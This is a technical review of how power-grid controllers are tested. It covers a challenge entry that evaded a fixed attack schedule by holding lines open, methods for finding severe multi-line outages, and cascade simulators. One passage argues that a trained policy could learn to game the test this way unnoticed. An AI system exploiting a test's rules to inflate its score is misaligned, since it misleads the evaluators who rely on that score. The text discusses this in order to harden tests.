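During the challenge's validation phase, the team ran 33 evaluations of 14 versions of its controller on 208 scenarios and used the results to decide which mechanisms to keep. Reusing the same scenarios this often can inflate the validation score. The submitted controller completed 184 of the 208 validation scenarios and scored 72.93. On the final test set, which the organisers kept hidden, it completed 189 of 208 scenarios but scored only 64.39.

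A controller can complete more runs and still score lower, because the score depends mainly on operating costs relative to doing nothing and partly on how much of the available renewable energy the controller uses. Scores range from −100 to 100. The team hasn't identified the cause of the drop or reported how many attacks occurred in the official runs. At the rate seen in the practice runs, about 17 of the roughly 3,300 attacks scheduled for the 208 final scenarios would have occurred.

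The challenge also let entrants retune their controllers on new training data, and the team used this step to choose between two sets of lines to hold open. During validation, the alternative set beat the original by 16.5 points on ten training scenarios, so the controller adopted it. The validation score rose by only 0.78, within the noise. In the final phase, the alternative trailed by 4.2 points on ten scenarios, and the controller kept the original. Ten scenarios were evidently too few to choose between the sets reliably.

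Earlier versions of the controller included learned components, but none brought a detectable benefit. A trained model that proposed extra actions improved the score too little to measure. The best trained model for ranking actions only matched the handwritten ranking, and a policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. The team also trained models to predict which actions would lead to survival 40 to 200 steps after an outage. These models scored between 0.57 and 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The team limits these conclusions to the models it tried.

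People designed the avoidance behaviour and coded it by hand, so the case exposes a weakness in the test but doesn't show a trained policy finding it. Still, a policy trained against the same opponent could earn more reward by leaving attackable lines disconnected, so training might well produce the same habit, possibly without anyone noticing. Testers can guard against this with little effort by publishing the number of scheduled attacks next to the number carried out. A controller that faced only 62 of 12,000 scheduled attacks would stand out, whether or not its developers had explained why.

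### Changing the test

The smallest fix is to use the rule in the public code, under which the opponent attacks another line if one is already out. Holding one line open per region would then no longer prevent attacks. But the opponent would still choose targets based on line loadings, which the controller influences. In principle, the controller could draw attacks to lines whose loss it can handle by putting more power through them.

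The tester can remove that influence by drawing both the times and the target lines before the run begins. If each of six lines is equally likely to be the target, holding one open avoids only a sixth of the attacks. Every controller also faces the same list of outages, which makes comparisons fairer. However, the test becomes somewhat less realistic, because a line's loading affects its risk of an outage. Many of the attacks also hit lightly loaded lines whose loss hardly matters, so the tester needs more runs to learn the same amount. The tester could instead weight the list by the loadings in a reference run, though these become less relevant as the controller changes the flows.

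Another approach is to test each controller under several attack protocols. A trick that relies on one protocol's rules would probably fail under the others, so comparing the controller's results would expose it. Tjhay and colleagues similarly tested controllers under three ways of corrupting their measurements, but had to normalise the results because survival times varied so much between the three. Organisers who want a single ranking would have to choose how much weight to give each protocol, because the weights can't be derived from outage records.

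Changing the protocols every year would make them even harder to exploit, but it would also make results hard to compare between years. Marchesini and colleagues already complain of this problem in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, each of which used different time series. Organisers could keep one protocol fixed for comparison and change the rest each year.

They could also withhold the protocol from developers, which would have made this device much harder to design. Hiding only the scenarios isn't enough. The Amsterdam team never saw the final 208 scenarios, but its device needed only the rule that governed the attacks. For the 2023 Delft competition, L2RPN (2023) also selected the validation data by the same rules as the final test data, so a controller fitted to those rules would have kept its advantage. Developers might still infer a lot about a hidden rule if they could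 submit 33 times and see the score each time.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a test. ARPA-E, the American energy-research agency, published the synthetic data from the third challenge of its Grid Optimization competition but not the industry scenarios, so outsiders cannot rerun that part of the test. In the AI4RealNet case, the flaw became public because entrants could learn how the opponent worked. Secrecy also makes a test somewhat less realistic, because operators know roughly which of their lines fail most often and a good controller should prepare for those failures. A test that hides all such information penalises sensible preparation as well as exploitation.

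The Amsterdam team proposes replacing the fixed protocol with an attacker that adapts its timing and targets to cause the greatest loss of supply or the highest costs. The team notes that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the spare capacity its controller gives up by keeping three lines open. Pan and colleagues trained an adversary of this kind against competition winners.

An adaptive attacker is a less realistic model of weather and equipment faults, which are not timed to do the most damage. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* explains that an attacker can easily end a run by disconnecting every line that supplies one customer load, so the simulator gives the attacker a budget. The size of that budget strongly affects whether the controller passes. Scores are also harder to compare, because each controller faces a different attacker. Outages drawn in advance seem better for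 producing scores that operators can compare across controllers, even though they ignore the effect of loading on risk.

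## Finding severe multiple-line outages on the IEEE 118-bus grid

An opponent that disconnects lines one at a time tries very few of the outages a grid could suffer. The IEEE 118-bus grid, which is the 118-substation test grid of the earlier sections, has 186 lines. (A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect.) If one power flow takes 10 milliseconds, which is an assumed figure, one processor needs this long to check every multiple outage:

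| Lines lost | Combinations | Time for one operating point | Time for all 8,064 steps of a four-week series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17,205 | 2.9 minutes | 16 days |
| 3 | 1,055,240 | 2.9 hours | 2.7 years |
| 4 | 48,277,230 | 5.6 days | 123 years |

These times cover only one power flow per outage, so they don't include a controller's response. Simulating a controller for a day in five-minute steps takes 288 power flows, so testing it on every triple outage from one operating point takes 35 days instead of three hours. Testers therefore look for fast ways to identify the severe outages and simulate only those in full.

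### Line outage distribution factors

In the DC approximation, a tester can find the effect of losing a line without solving the power flow again. Suppose someone injects t megawatts at one end of line x and withdraws them at the other end. Each line y carries a fixed share h_yx of that transfer, and x itself carries the share h_xx. Now choose t so that x carries exactly t in total. All the power entering x then comes from the injection, and all the power leaving it goes to the withdrawal, so the rest of the grid behaves as if x were gone. This requires

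$$f_x + h_{xx}\,t = t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{f_x}{1-h_{xx}}$$

where f_x is the flow on x before the outage. The flow on y changes by h_yx times t. Dividing that change by f_x gives the line outage distribution factor, the fraction of the lost line's flow that moves to y:

$$L_{yx} = \frac{f'_y - f_y}{f_x} = \frac{h_{yx}}{1-h_{xx}}$$

The three parallel lines have reactances of 1, 1 and 2 and carry 120, 120 and 60 MW. Any transfer between their ends splits 40:40:20. If the first line fails, the factor is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, for the second line and 0.2/0.6, or one third, for the third. The second line therefore gains 80 MW and the third gains 40 MW. Their new flows are 200 and 100 MW, the same as in the direct calculation.

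Adding two single-outage effects together doesn't give the effect of a double outage. If the first two lines both fail, the sum puts 40 + 40 MW on the third, for a total of 140 MW, when that line must actually carry all 300. The sum leaves out the flow that each failed line would have passed to the other. Let T_x be everything that x sheds onto other lines, including what it would have picked up from y:

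$$T_x = f_x + L_{xy}T_y, \qquad T_y = f_y + L_{yx}T_x$$

Solving these gives the formula that Turitsyn and Kaplunovich (2012), in *Fast Algorithm for N-2 Contingency Problem*, use for the flow on any other line z:

$$f'_z - f_z = \frac{L_{zx}(f_x + L_{xy}f_y) + L_{zy}(f_y + L_{yx}f_x)}{1-L_{xy}L_{yx}}$$

In the example, each T is (120 + 80)/(1 − 4/9) = 360 MW. A third of each goes to the remaining line, raising its flow by 240 MW to 300 MW.

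The denominator is zero when losing the two lines splits the grid into separate islands. Turitsyn and Kaplunovich leave those pairs out because the result depends on how each island rebalances supply and demand. A tester has to examine them separately, since an island without enough generation can't supply all its customers.

### Ranking outages and ruling out the safe ones

The older way to shorten the list is to give each outage a single score, called a performance index, and to study only the highest scorers in detail. A common form adds up the loading of every line as a fraction of its limit, after raising each to an even power:

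$$PI = \sum_l \left(\frac{f_l}{f_l^{\max}}\right)^{2n}$$

A single sum can hide an overload, an error known as masking. Suppose outage A leaves one line at 130% of its limit and nine at 40%, while outage B leaves all ten at 90%. Summing the squared loadings gives 3.1 for A and 8.1 for B, so the harmless outage ranks first. Summing eighth powers gives 8.2 for A and 4.3 for B, which reverses the order, but on a larger grid enough lines at 90% would outweigh the overload again. *The most frequent N-k line outages occur in motifs* (Zhou, Dobson and Wang, 2022) describes a variant that scores only the amount by which a quantity exceeds its limit, which should avoid this problem.

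Two commercial planning programs choose double outages by ranking lines for the first outage, removing the chosen line, and then ranking the remaining lines for the second. The resulting short list will favour pairs whose first outage already looks bad, and it can miss pairs that matter only when both lines are out.

Turitsyn and Kaplunovich proposed a method that misses nothing within the DC model. They rewrote the overload condition for line z as

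$$A_{xy}B_{xz} + A_{yx}B_{yz} > 1$$

B_xz is the share of z's spare capacity that losing x alone would use. A_xy corrects for the interaction between the two failed lines and is close to 1 for most pairs, because a lost line's flow mostly goes to its near neighbours. For each line x, the algorithm finds the largest B_xz over all the lines z that losing x could affect. Suppose losing x uses at most 30% of any line's spare capacity, losing y uses at most 40%, and both correction factors are 1. The total cannot exceed 70% on any line, so the pair is safe and comes off the list. If the figures were 60% and 70%, the pair would stay on the list, although the two effects might fall on different lines and overload neither. Repeating the procedure on the remaining pairs tightens the limits.

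On a model of the Polish grid with 3,269 lines, two rounds of screening cut 5.3 million pairs of lines to 6,128. An exhaustive check found 524 dangerous pairs, all of them on the shortened list. This count excludes overloads that a single outage would cause. At 10 milliseconds per pair, checking the shortened list takes about one minute, compared with about 15 hours for all pairs.

The method works because most pairs of outages on a healthy grid are harmless, which is less true of a grid under stress. In *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment*, Kaplunovich and Turitsyn (2013) applied it to pairs of failed generators, then raised demand and generation by 10%. The number of dangerous pairs rose from 89 to 5,492, and the list of candidates after one round grew from 189 to 6,270. Most of these pairs overloaded the same nearly full line, and only 29 candidates remained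 once the researchers handled that line separately.

The guarantee covers only double outages, and it has the DC model's weaknesses on voltage and stressed grids. Kaplunovich and Turitsyn didn't know whether a version for larger outages could avoid the exponential growth in the number of combinations.

### Searching for the outage that sheds the most load

An overload matters less if the operator can correct it. Cho, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids*, look instead for the outage that leaves the most customers without power after the best possible response. This is an optimisation on two levels:

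$$\max_{x \in X_k} \eta(x), \qquad \eta(x) = \min_{y \in Y(x)} \text{load shed}(y, x)$$

An attacker chooses x, a set of at most k lines to disconnect. An operator then chooses y, the new generator outputs, voltages and load cuts, to shed as little load as the AC equations and the grid's limits allow. Evaluating each set of lines requires solving the operator's problem. Cho and colleagues report an average of 24 seconds per solution for the 118-bus grid, so evaluating all 1.76 billion sets of five lines one at a time would take over 1,300 years.

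Cho and colleagues trained a neural network to predict η from the line outages and the level of demand. Because the network's output is piecewise linear, an optimisation program can search directly for the outage with the highest predicted load shed. Such a search tends to select outages whose load shed the network greatly overestimates, so they also required each candidate to satisfy a simplified version of the AC equations. Finally, they solved the operator's full problem for up to ten of the top candidates and kept the most severe outage.

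On the 118-bus grid, the load shed in the outages the search found differed from the true worst case by 5.8% on average. Splitting the network into five parts, one for each area of the grid, reduced the average gap to 3.7%, and a search took about 13 seconds. The largest gap was 18.6%, so an individual result can still fall well short of the worst case.

The search covered only 15 of the grid's lines, few enough to compute the true worst case by solving all 3,003 sets of five, which took about 20 hours for each level of demand. Cho and colleagues chose those lines by first enumerating three-line outages at normal demand. When they widened the search to 31 lines but trained on only a tenth of the additional combinations, the average gap rose to 11.2% and the largest to 37.4%. They also excluded any outage that splits the grid. Their results show that searching a known weak area can be fast,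 but finding that area still took a large enumeration. A less computationally demanding screen might be able to find it. They cite a method that kept the worst four-line outage on the 118-bus grid while searching about 0.14% of the combinations, or roughly 68,000 sets.

An optimiser can also stop at an outage that is worse than similar outages but not the worst overall. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help*, demonstrated this on security-constrained dispatch, the problem of running generators cheaply while keeping the grid within limits after outages. They alternated between improving the dispatch and improving ten attacks on it. On a 14-bus grid, the final dispatch withstood all ten attacks, but 17.7% of a million random contingencies broke voltage or power limits. That percentage depends on the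 outage probabilities they assumed, so it isn't a failure rate for a real grid, but it does show that the ten attacks missed many harmful contingencies.

Their alternative draws attacks at random, with probability proportional to

$$p_0(y)\,e^{S(y)}$$

where p₀ is the prior probability of contingency y and S is its severity. The sampler moves towards more severe and more likely contingencies, but adds random steps that let it leave a local peak. None of the million random contingencies was worse than those it predicted. The resulting dispatch cost more on average, as one would expect of a more cautious one. How the method trades severity against likelihood depends on the units of S, which includes a large penalty chosen by the tester, so a different penalty would produce a different set of attacks. Dawson and Fan tested only two small grids, with 14 and 57 buses. Their check against random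 contingencies is easy to copy, though, and any tester who relies on an optimiser should probably do it.

### Generating severe outages with a diffusion model

*Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (Mai, Xiao and Weng, 2026) generates outages directly with a diffusion model, whereas optimisation and pruning both start from a defined list of combinations. A diffusion model, the kind of neural network that many image generators use, learns to turn random noise into examples that resemble its training data.

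They first ran AC power flows for every single-line outage at many operating points and trained a second network on the results to predict severity. They used this network to score random multiple-line outages, kept the highest scorers, and checked them with AC power flow. They then trained the diffusion model on these outages, giving severe ones more weight. Given a new operating point, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, while the severity network steers it towards worse outages. They take the k lines with the highest final values as the outage and check it with an AC power flow.

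On the 118-bus grid, with 2 to 15 lines out, the 50 worst generated outages had an average severity of about 430, compared with 250 for the 50 worst random ones. Over all 200 outages at each operating point, the averages were 310 and 130. Severity here means the largest change in power on any line plus the largest deviation in voltage. It doesn't account for line limits, so a large shift onto a line with plenty of room counts as more severe than a small shift that overloads a nearly full line. The averages also exclude outages for which the AC power flow found no solution, about 13% of those generated across the four test grids, and some of these may have been the worst.

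These curves compare the model only with uniform random sampling, which is a weak competitor. Mai and colleagues also plot the spread of severities for several other learned methods, which their model beats. They did not compare it with distribution factors or a worst-case search, which an engineer would otherwise use. They also did not measure what fraction of all severe outages the model finds, though they could easily have done so on their 14-bus grid, where 20 lines give only 6,175 possible outages of two to four lines.

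The paper's coverage guarantee is weaker than its name suggests. If a fraction p of generated outages is severe, the probability that B independent ones include no severe outage is

$$(1-p)^B$$

If the probability p that a sampled outage is severe is 10%, testing 44 outages gives a 99% chance of finding at least one severe case. This is useful for showing that a problem exists, but the guarantee covers only one severe outage, and a grid may have hundreds. The value of p also comes from earlier operating points, so the guarantee may not hold on a day when conditions are different.

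A separate theorem assumes that the model closely matches the true distribution of outages and their severities. If ε limits the mismatch, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, the model gives the worst fraction δ of outages a probability of at least

$$\delta - \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

For the worst 1%, this is above zero only if ε is below 0.0002, and Mai and colleagues did not measure ε. The assumption also conflicts with the design, because they trained and steered the model to produce severe outages more often than they occur in the true distribution. A model that matched that distribution perfectly would produce one of the worst 1% only once in a hundred attempts.

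The theorem's final formula cannot be right as printed. If the model is perfect and "severe" means the worst 10% of outages, the formula implies that at least 500 of 1,000 generated outages will almost certainly be severe, when the true number would be about 100. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem.

### Which lines fail together

None of these severity measures accounts for how often an outage happens. Zhou and colleagues studied records from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in the American Northwest. Its network of 528 lines has 139,128 possible pairs, and only 2,116 of them, or 1.5%, share a bus. Those pairs accounted for 317 of the 392 double outages over 14 years, or 81%. A pair that shares a bus was therefore about 270 times as likely to fail together as a pair that doesn't.

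Larger outages followed similar patterns, which Zhou and colleagues call motifs. In 58% of triple outages, all three lines met at one bus, compared with 0.02% if every combination of three lines were equally likely to fail. Faulty equipment in one section of a substation can disconnect every line attached to that section, and a stuck circuit breaker can force other breakers to open. One lightning strike can also take out two lines on the same tower.

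They then listed every pair of lines that share a bus, and every three lines that meet at one bus or form a triangle. This list of 6,831 outages covered 78% of the multiple outages in the next five years of records, compared with about 10% for a random list of 10,000. For their reconstructed New York network of 1,695 lines, a list of 10,000 outages drawn using the same kinds of pattern covered 74% of later multiple outages.

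Multiplying line outage probabilities as if they were independent will therefore badly underestimate how often the most common double outages occur. These outages may also be among the more harmful, because lines that share a bus are often electrically close, so each would have taken up much of the other's flow. The 118-bus opponent's one-line-per-area rule leaves out most outages of this kind, and so does any search that excludes outages that split the grid. For example, losing all three lines at a three-line substation cuts it off from the grid.

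The 118-bus grid is a test case with no outage records. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the common patterns on such grids, which seems reasonable because the two American systems agree closely. They recommend separate lists for sabotage, earthquakes and solar storms, since records of ordinary faults are a poor guide to these events. About a fifth of the later outages were also not among the 6,831 combinations, so a tester still needs some others.

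### Learned controllers run through every outage

The most direct approach is to let the controller respond to each outage on the list. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* does this for every set of one to five lines on Grid2Op's 14-bus grid, which has 20 lines. The tests also use 25% extra load and an opponent that can attack at every step. The agent uses one trained policy in normal conditions and another when a line's loading passes a threshold.

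*Quantum-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Security Assessment* (Peter and Korkali, 2025) describes a similar test of an agent that took part of its input from a quantum computer. Peter and Korkali raised line loading by 20% and limited the number of attacks the opponent could make. The table shows the average number of steps survived, with a calculated ceiling in the last column. The later test had a limit of 100 steps, and the earlier one appears to have had the same limit.

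| Lines lost | Outages | No action | Dual-policy agent | Quantum-enhanced agent | Ceiling if one line's loss ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 70.20 | 95.10 | – | about 95 |
| 2 | 190 | 37.45 | 98.97 | 98.95 | about 90 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 15.28 | 99.05 | 99.04 | about 85 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 4.56 | 99.13 | 99.11 | about 80 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 0.93 | 99.11 | – | about 75 |

Both agents' near-perfect results are hard to believe. The dual-policy agent did better after losing five lines than after losing one. On the usual Grid2Op version of this grid, one generator connects through a single line, so losing that line ends the run whatever the controller does. The line is in one tenth of the pairs and a quarter of the sets of five, which limits how high the averages can be. The average for single outages is within its limit, but all the others are well above theirs. Either the researchers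 changed the grid or the rule for ending a run, or some lines they meant to disconnect were still in service.

Two other details add to the doubt. The two agents' averages agree to within 0.02 steps, although the agents, opponents and loads all differed. Under the published formula, the earlier opponent disconnects every line on the grid whenever none is heavily loaded. No agent could survive that, so the actual tests must not have followed the formula.

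Even if the averages are right, they don't show which outages the agent fails on, which is what a developer most needs to know. An average of 99.11 over 15,504 outages would be consistent with about 140 immediate blackouts. Peter and Korkali attribute their agent's rare failures to initial conditions specific to the grid, but they don't list the outages involved.

### Why a ranking made without the controller can miss its failures

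Distribution factors, performance indices and the diffusion model all score an outage without accounting for any response to it. Suppose outage A pushes a line to 125% of its limit, but a nearby gas plant can relieve it in time. Outage B pushes a line to only 105% but also disconnects the gas plant. A ranking by overload puts A first, even though the controller fails only on B. Similarly, two controllers in the 2020 competition had weak N-1 rewards but survived attacks well.

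A learned controller may also handle a severe outage that was common in training but mishandle a milder one that did not appear in training. A fixed ranking of outages would give every controller the same list, whereas an adversary trained against a particular controller could produce a list specific to it.

The list also becomes outdated as the controller acts, because distribution factors depend on which lines are in service and how the substations connect them. The Amsterdam controller held three lines open, so a ranking for the fully connected grid, which a tester would normally screen, could not show which further outages the controller's network could withstand.

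The two-level search assumes the best possible response to each outage. Its η is the least load that any controller with the same powers could shed, so an outage with an η of zero can still cause a blackout if the controller responds badly. An outage with a high η may reveal little about the controller, because even a perfect one would have to cut customers off. Subtracting η from the load the controller loses would give a better measure of its mistakes. If the controller can also switch lines or split substations, the operator's problem would have to include those actions, which would make it much harder to solve.

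On the 118-bus grid, a tester can run the controller on all 17,205 double outages instead of ranking them. Simulating a day after each pair takes about 14 hours of power-flow time from one operating point, plus the controller's computing time. For triples, the tester could test those flagged by a DC screen, those that match common patterns in outage records, and a random sample of the rest. Any failure in the random sample would be one the screening missed. The tester can also use blackouts that occur under the controller to guide a search, for example by adapting Random Chemistry, which starts with a large set of outages that causes a blackout and removes outages from the set until only the necessary ones remain.

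## Finding outages that start cascading blackouts on a model of the Polish grid

Eppstein and Hines (2012), in *A “Random Chemistry” Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure*, ran the Random Chemistry search on a model of the Polish grid at its 2004 winter peak, with 2,383 buses, 2,896 lines and transformers, and 24.6 GW of demand. They found 148,243 sets of two to five outages, where each set starts a large blackout in their cascade simulator. They suggest using such sets to test control systems meant to stop cascades. The usefulness of such a test depends mostly on the simulator, especially on how fast it lets lines trip.

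### How the search shrinks a set of outages

The modelled grid can lose any single line or transformer without a blackout, which here means that at least 10% of buses lose their connection to the largest surviving part of the grid. Each search has three steps:

1. Disconnect 80 randomly chosen lines and transformers at once and simulate the result. This usually causes a blackout within a few tries.
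2. Test random halves of the 80, up to 20 of them, until one still causes a blackout. Keep that half and shrink it again in the same way, to 20, 14, 10, 7 and then 5 outages. If 20 tries fail at any size, abandon the search and start again.
3. Remove single outages from the last five until the blackout needs every outage that remains.

The method works because adding outages to a dangerous set usually leaves it dangerous, as Clarfeld and Eppstein (2019) note in *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs with Variable-Cost Tests*. The search is more likely to find small sets because a random half of the outages is more likely to contain every member of a small set. Suppose the only danger among the 80 outages comes from one pair. A random half contains both members about 25% of the time, so at least one of 20 tries will almost certainly keep the pair. If the danger comes from a set of five instead, a random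 half contains all five only 2.7% of the time, and 20 tries keep the set in about 43% of searches.

| Outages in the set | Distinct sets found | Estimated total | Simulations per find | Simulations per find by random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 336 | 338 | 151 | 12,476 |
| 3 | 25,059 | about 26,900 | 251 | about 150,000 |
| 4 | 95,677 | – | 471 | – |
| 5 | 27,171 | – | 1,884 | – |

Eppstein and Hines completed 735,500 successful searches. A sample of 1,000 took about 75 simulations each, including abandoned attempts, which implies roughly 55 million simulations in total. For pairs, the saving is smaller than it appears from the table. The last new pair was found within the first 35,500 successful searches, or about 2.7 million simulations, whereas simulating every pair would have taken 4.2 million. The method's main advantage is with triples, of which there are four billion.

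### Estimating how many dangerous sets exist

As the list grows, the search finds more and more sets it already has. If m sets exist and the search has found i of them, the next find is new with probability (m − i)/m. A new set therefore appears once in every Δ = m/(m − i) finds on average, which gives

$$\hat m = \frac{i\,\Delta}{\Delta - 1}$$

With 300 distinct pairs on the list and one new pair in every ten finds, the estimate is 300 × 10/9, or about 333. The formula assumes the search is equally likely to find every set of a given size. If some are harder to find, the estimate will be too low.

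*Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein, 2014) used a more flexible curve because it fitted the counts better. The curve gave an estimate of 540 dangerous pairs, which an exhaustive search confirmed. The study used the same Polish grid but raised demand by 10%, changed some line limits and the generator dispatch, and counted a blackout as the loss of at least 5% of demand. These changes raised the number of dangerous pairs from 336 to 540 and the estimate for triples from about 26,900 to about 64,000, so the counts depend heavily on the operating point and the failure criterion.

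Rezaei and colleagues also multiplied each blackout's size by the probability of the outages that start it, to estimate the average demand lost to large blackouts. After a million simulations, their 95% interval was 50.1 to 50.4 kW, compared with 44.5 to 62.8 kW for crude Monte Carlo. The gain in precision is impressive, but the interval covers only sampling error. Rezaei and colleagues had no failure rates for Polish lines, so they assigned rates at random. They also treated outages as independent, although records from real grids show that neighbouring lines often fail together.

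The dangerous sets are hard to spot without simulating them. Line outage distribution factors flagged 186,428 pairs on the original Polish model as causing an overload, but only 220 of those led to a blackout. The other 116 dangerous pairs split the grid, so the factors could not be calculated for them. A search that left out every line and transformer carrying less than 50 MW would have missed 12% of the dangerous pairs and 49% of the triples.

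### One cascade, step by step

After removing the chosen components, Eppstein and Hines's simulator repeats the following steps:

1. Check whether the grid has split into islands. In each new island, raise or lower generation as far as the machines can manage in the time that has passed. If there is still too much generation, disconnect generators, smallest first. If there is too little, cut all customers in the island by the same percentage.
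2. Recompute the flows with the DC approximation.
3. Add up how far and for how long each overloaded line has exceeded its limit.
4. Move the clock forward to the moment when the next line trips, disconnect it, and start again.

The simulation ends when no line is overloaded or when the grid meets the blackout criterion. A line trips after five seconds at 50% above its limit, and the rule for other overloads is

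$$\int \left(f - f^{\max}\right) dt = 2.5\, f^{\max}$$

with time in seconds. A line at 125% of its limit therefore lasts ten seconds, and a line at 110% lasts 25. Eppstein and Hines use this timer as a rough stand-in for several processes, including a hot line sagging into trees and an operator losing patience with an overload. In reality, some of these take minutes.

### What each kind of simulator leaves out

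| Model | What it follows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-steady DC, such as OPA and DCSIMSEP | Active-power flows after each trip | Voltage collapse, unstable generators, and protection that responds to voltage |
| Quasi-steady AC | Voltages and reactive power as well | The swings between one steady state and the next |
| Dynamic, such as COSMIC | Generator speeds, voltages and protection timers from moment to moment | Most operator decisions, and any equipment for which the tester lacks data |

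The simulator used on the Polish grid, later named DCSIMSEP, assumes that operators can do little during a cascade, whereas OPA keeps adjusting generators to bring lines back within their limits. A learned controller would look better in OPA, because OPA already makes some of the corrections the controller would make. Neither simulator could reproduce the Iberian blackout of April 2025, which spread through excessive voltage.

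Sometimes an AC model's equations have no solution, and the tester must decide whether that means a real voltage collapse or just a numerical failure. Dynamic models have the same problem and are much slower. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Dai, Preece and Panteli, 2022) reports that simulating 1,000 double outages on a 200-bus grid took 14.8 hours on a desktop computer, or 53 seconds each. DCSIMSEP takes less than half a second per simulation on the Polish grid, which is twelve times as large. At 53 seconds each, 55 million simulations would take over 90 years on one machine.

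Longer time steps make the simulation run faster but can miss events. When Dai and colleagues lengthened the step from 0.01 to 0.3 seconds, the average demand lost fell from 47.4 to 39.5 MW, because the simulator skipped some of the automatic load shedding.

### How well the simulators agree

In *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2014) ran the 336 dangerous Polish pairs through a DC simulator and COSMIC, their dynamic model. For each pair, they divided the number of lines that failed in both simulations by the number that failed in either. This ratio averaged 0.19 overall and 0.35 for the first ten line outages. A ratio of 0.35 means that about half the lines match if the two lists are equally long, so the paper's conclusion that the models largely agree in the early stages is generous.

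The two simulators' outcomes differed more. On average, the DC simulator lost 27 lines and 3,040 MW of demand, while COSMIC lost fewer than eight lines and 23,873 MW, almost all of Poland's demand. COSMIC's results thus support the claim that these pairs are dangerous, but they exaggerate the effects to an unknown degree. COSMIC treats any part of the grid whose equations it can't solve as blacked out. In a separate batch of 1,200 random pairs, it counted 31 as complete blackouts for this reason. Changing only how demand responds to voltage raised the average loss in such batches from 644 to 889 MW.

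Dai and colleagues also compared a DC model with a dynamic one on their 200-bus grid. The DC model produced longer cascades because it disconnected every overloaded line at once. In the dynamic model, the most overloaded lines tripped first, which sometimes relieved the others. The DC model also underestimated small losses of demand because it had no frequency swings to trigger load shedding. In both models, cascades sped up over roughly the first six rounds of outages, as recorded cascades do in their early stages.

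Researchers often validate a simulator by comparing statistics of this kind with historical records. The most common test is whether blackout sizes have a heavy tail, meaning very large blackouts are far more frequent than a bell curve would predict. The sizes of real blackouts have a heavy tail, as do those in both COSMIC and DC models. A match is reasonable evidence that a simulator produces a realistic mix of small and large blackouts. But it's weak evidence that a given pair of outages will start a cascade, or that the lines will trip in the simulated order, because two models can both produce a heavy tail and still differ in most of the lines that fail. For testing a controller, the order matters more than the distribution of sizes, because the controller has to respond to particular lines at particular moments.

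Outage records give little information about the order in which lines fail. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network*, a 2015 analysis of 10,942 outages at one utility, notes that the data give times only to the nearest minute, so the sequence within a rapid burst is often unknown. Reproducing one well-documented blackout is a stricter check on a simulator, but Dai and colleagues consider it an open question whether tuning a simulator to a past blackout makes it better at predicting others.

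### When small differences in protection change the outcome

Protection systems determine which lines trip, and their timing varies slightly between operations. In *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems*, Sabot, Labeau and Henneaux (2025) measured the effect of this variation on RTS-GMLC, a 73-bus test grid with a modern mix of wind, solar and gas. Their method, probabilistic dynamic security assessment, runs dynamic simulations of many contingencies at many operating points and weights each result by its probability.

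Every scenario began with a short circuit on a line, which protection normally clears in 100 milliseconds. The grid always survived when the fault was cleared that quickly, so Sabot and colleagues simulated two kinds of malfunction. In 114 contingencies, the main protection failed and a backup cleared the fault in 200 milliseconds. In another 594, a circuit breaker stuck and the backup had to disconnect a neighbouring line too. A stuck breaker is a more realistic source of double outages than two independent failures, which they describe as very rare.

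The assessment took about 157,000 simulations and 400 core-hours. Only about 3% of the scenarios led to any loss of supply, and ten of the 708 contingencies accounted for more than 40% of the total risk. The worst was a fault on a line serving a large wind farm, which was most dangerous when wind output was high and demand was low. Rezaei and colleagues similarly found that blackout risk on the Polish grid fell as demand rose above its normal peak, because the dispatch relied more on local power stations. Testing only the hours of highest demand could miss the worst cases on both grids.

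To study protection, Sabot and colleagues let each breaker take between 70 and 90 milliseconds to open and gave the relays that detect faults a measurement accuracy of 10%. Using an indicator, they flagged 834 of the 4,329 harmful scenarios as ones in which such differences might change the sequence of trips. They then ran each flagged scenario five times with different settings. The consequences changed from run to run in 408 of them, or about 9% of all the harmful scenarios.

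A controller that passes one of those scenarios once may therefore fail it on the next run, even with the same grid and initial fault. Testers should repeat such scenarios and report how often the controller succeeds. The 9% may be too low, because five runs can miss an unusual outcome and the study left out unwanted trips, in which protection disconnects healthy equipment. Sabot and colleagues note that most historical blackouts began with a single failure that hidden protection faults or other factors made worse.

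### Putting a learned controller inside the cascade

Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, trained a controller to interrupt cascades while they spread. An influence graph links each outage to those that tend to follow it. They extended this idea so that the controller accounts for every line lost so far and the loading of the rest. In each round, it may open one line or do nothing. Opening a line can stop a cascade by redirecting power away from lines about to overload.

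The simulator is built on Grid2Op. In each round, it balances the islands and computes the flows, and then the controller acts. The simulator recomputes the flows and trips each line that is still overloaded, with a probability that rises from zero at the line's limit to one at 150% of it. The next round starts with the remaining grid. Training began from a policy that always did nothing, so the controller had to learn when intervening was worthwhile.

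They tested it on 1,000 cascades each on the 14-bus and 118-bus grids, using the simulator it had trained in. On the larger grid, the controller clearly reduced the number of rounds and of lines lost, but it reduced load shedding only slightly. The reward explains why. Leaving out the small cost of acting and a penalty of 100 when the power flow has no solution, the controller's reward in a round that continues the cascade is

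$$R_t = -1 - 100\left(1-e^{-0.01N_t}\right) - \frac{L_{t-1}-L_t}{L_{t-1}}$$

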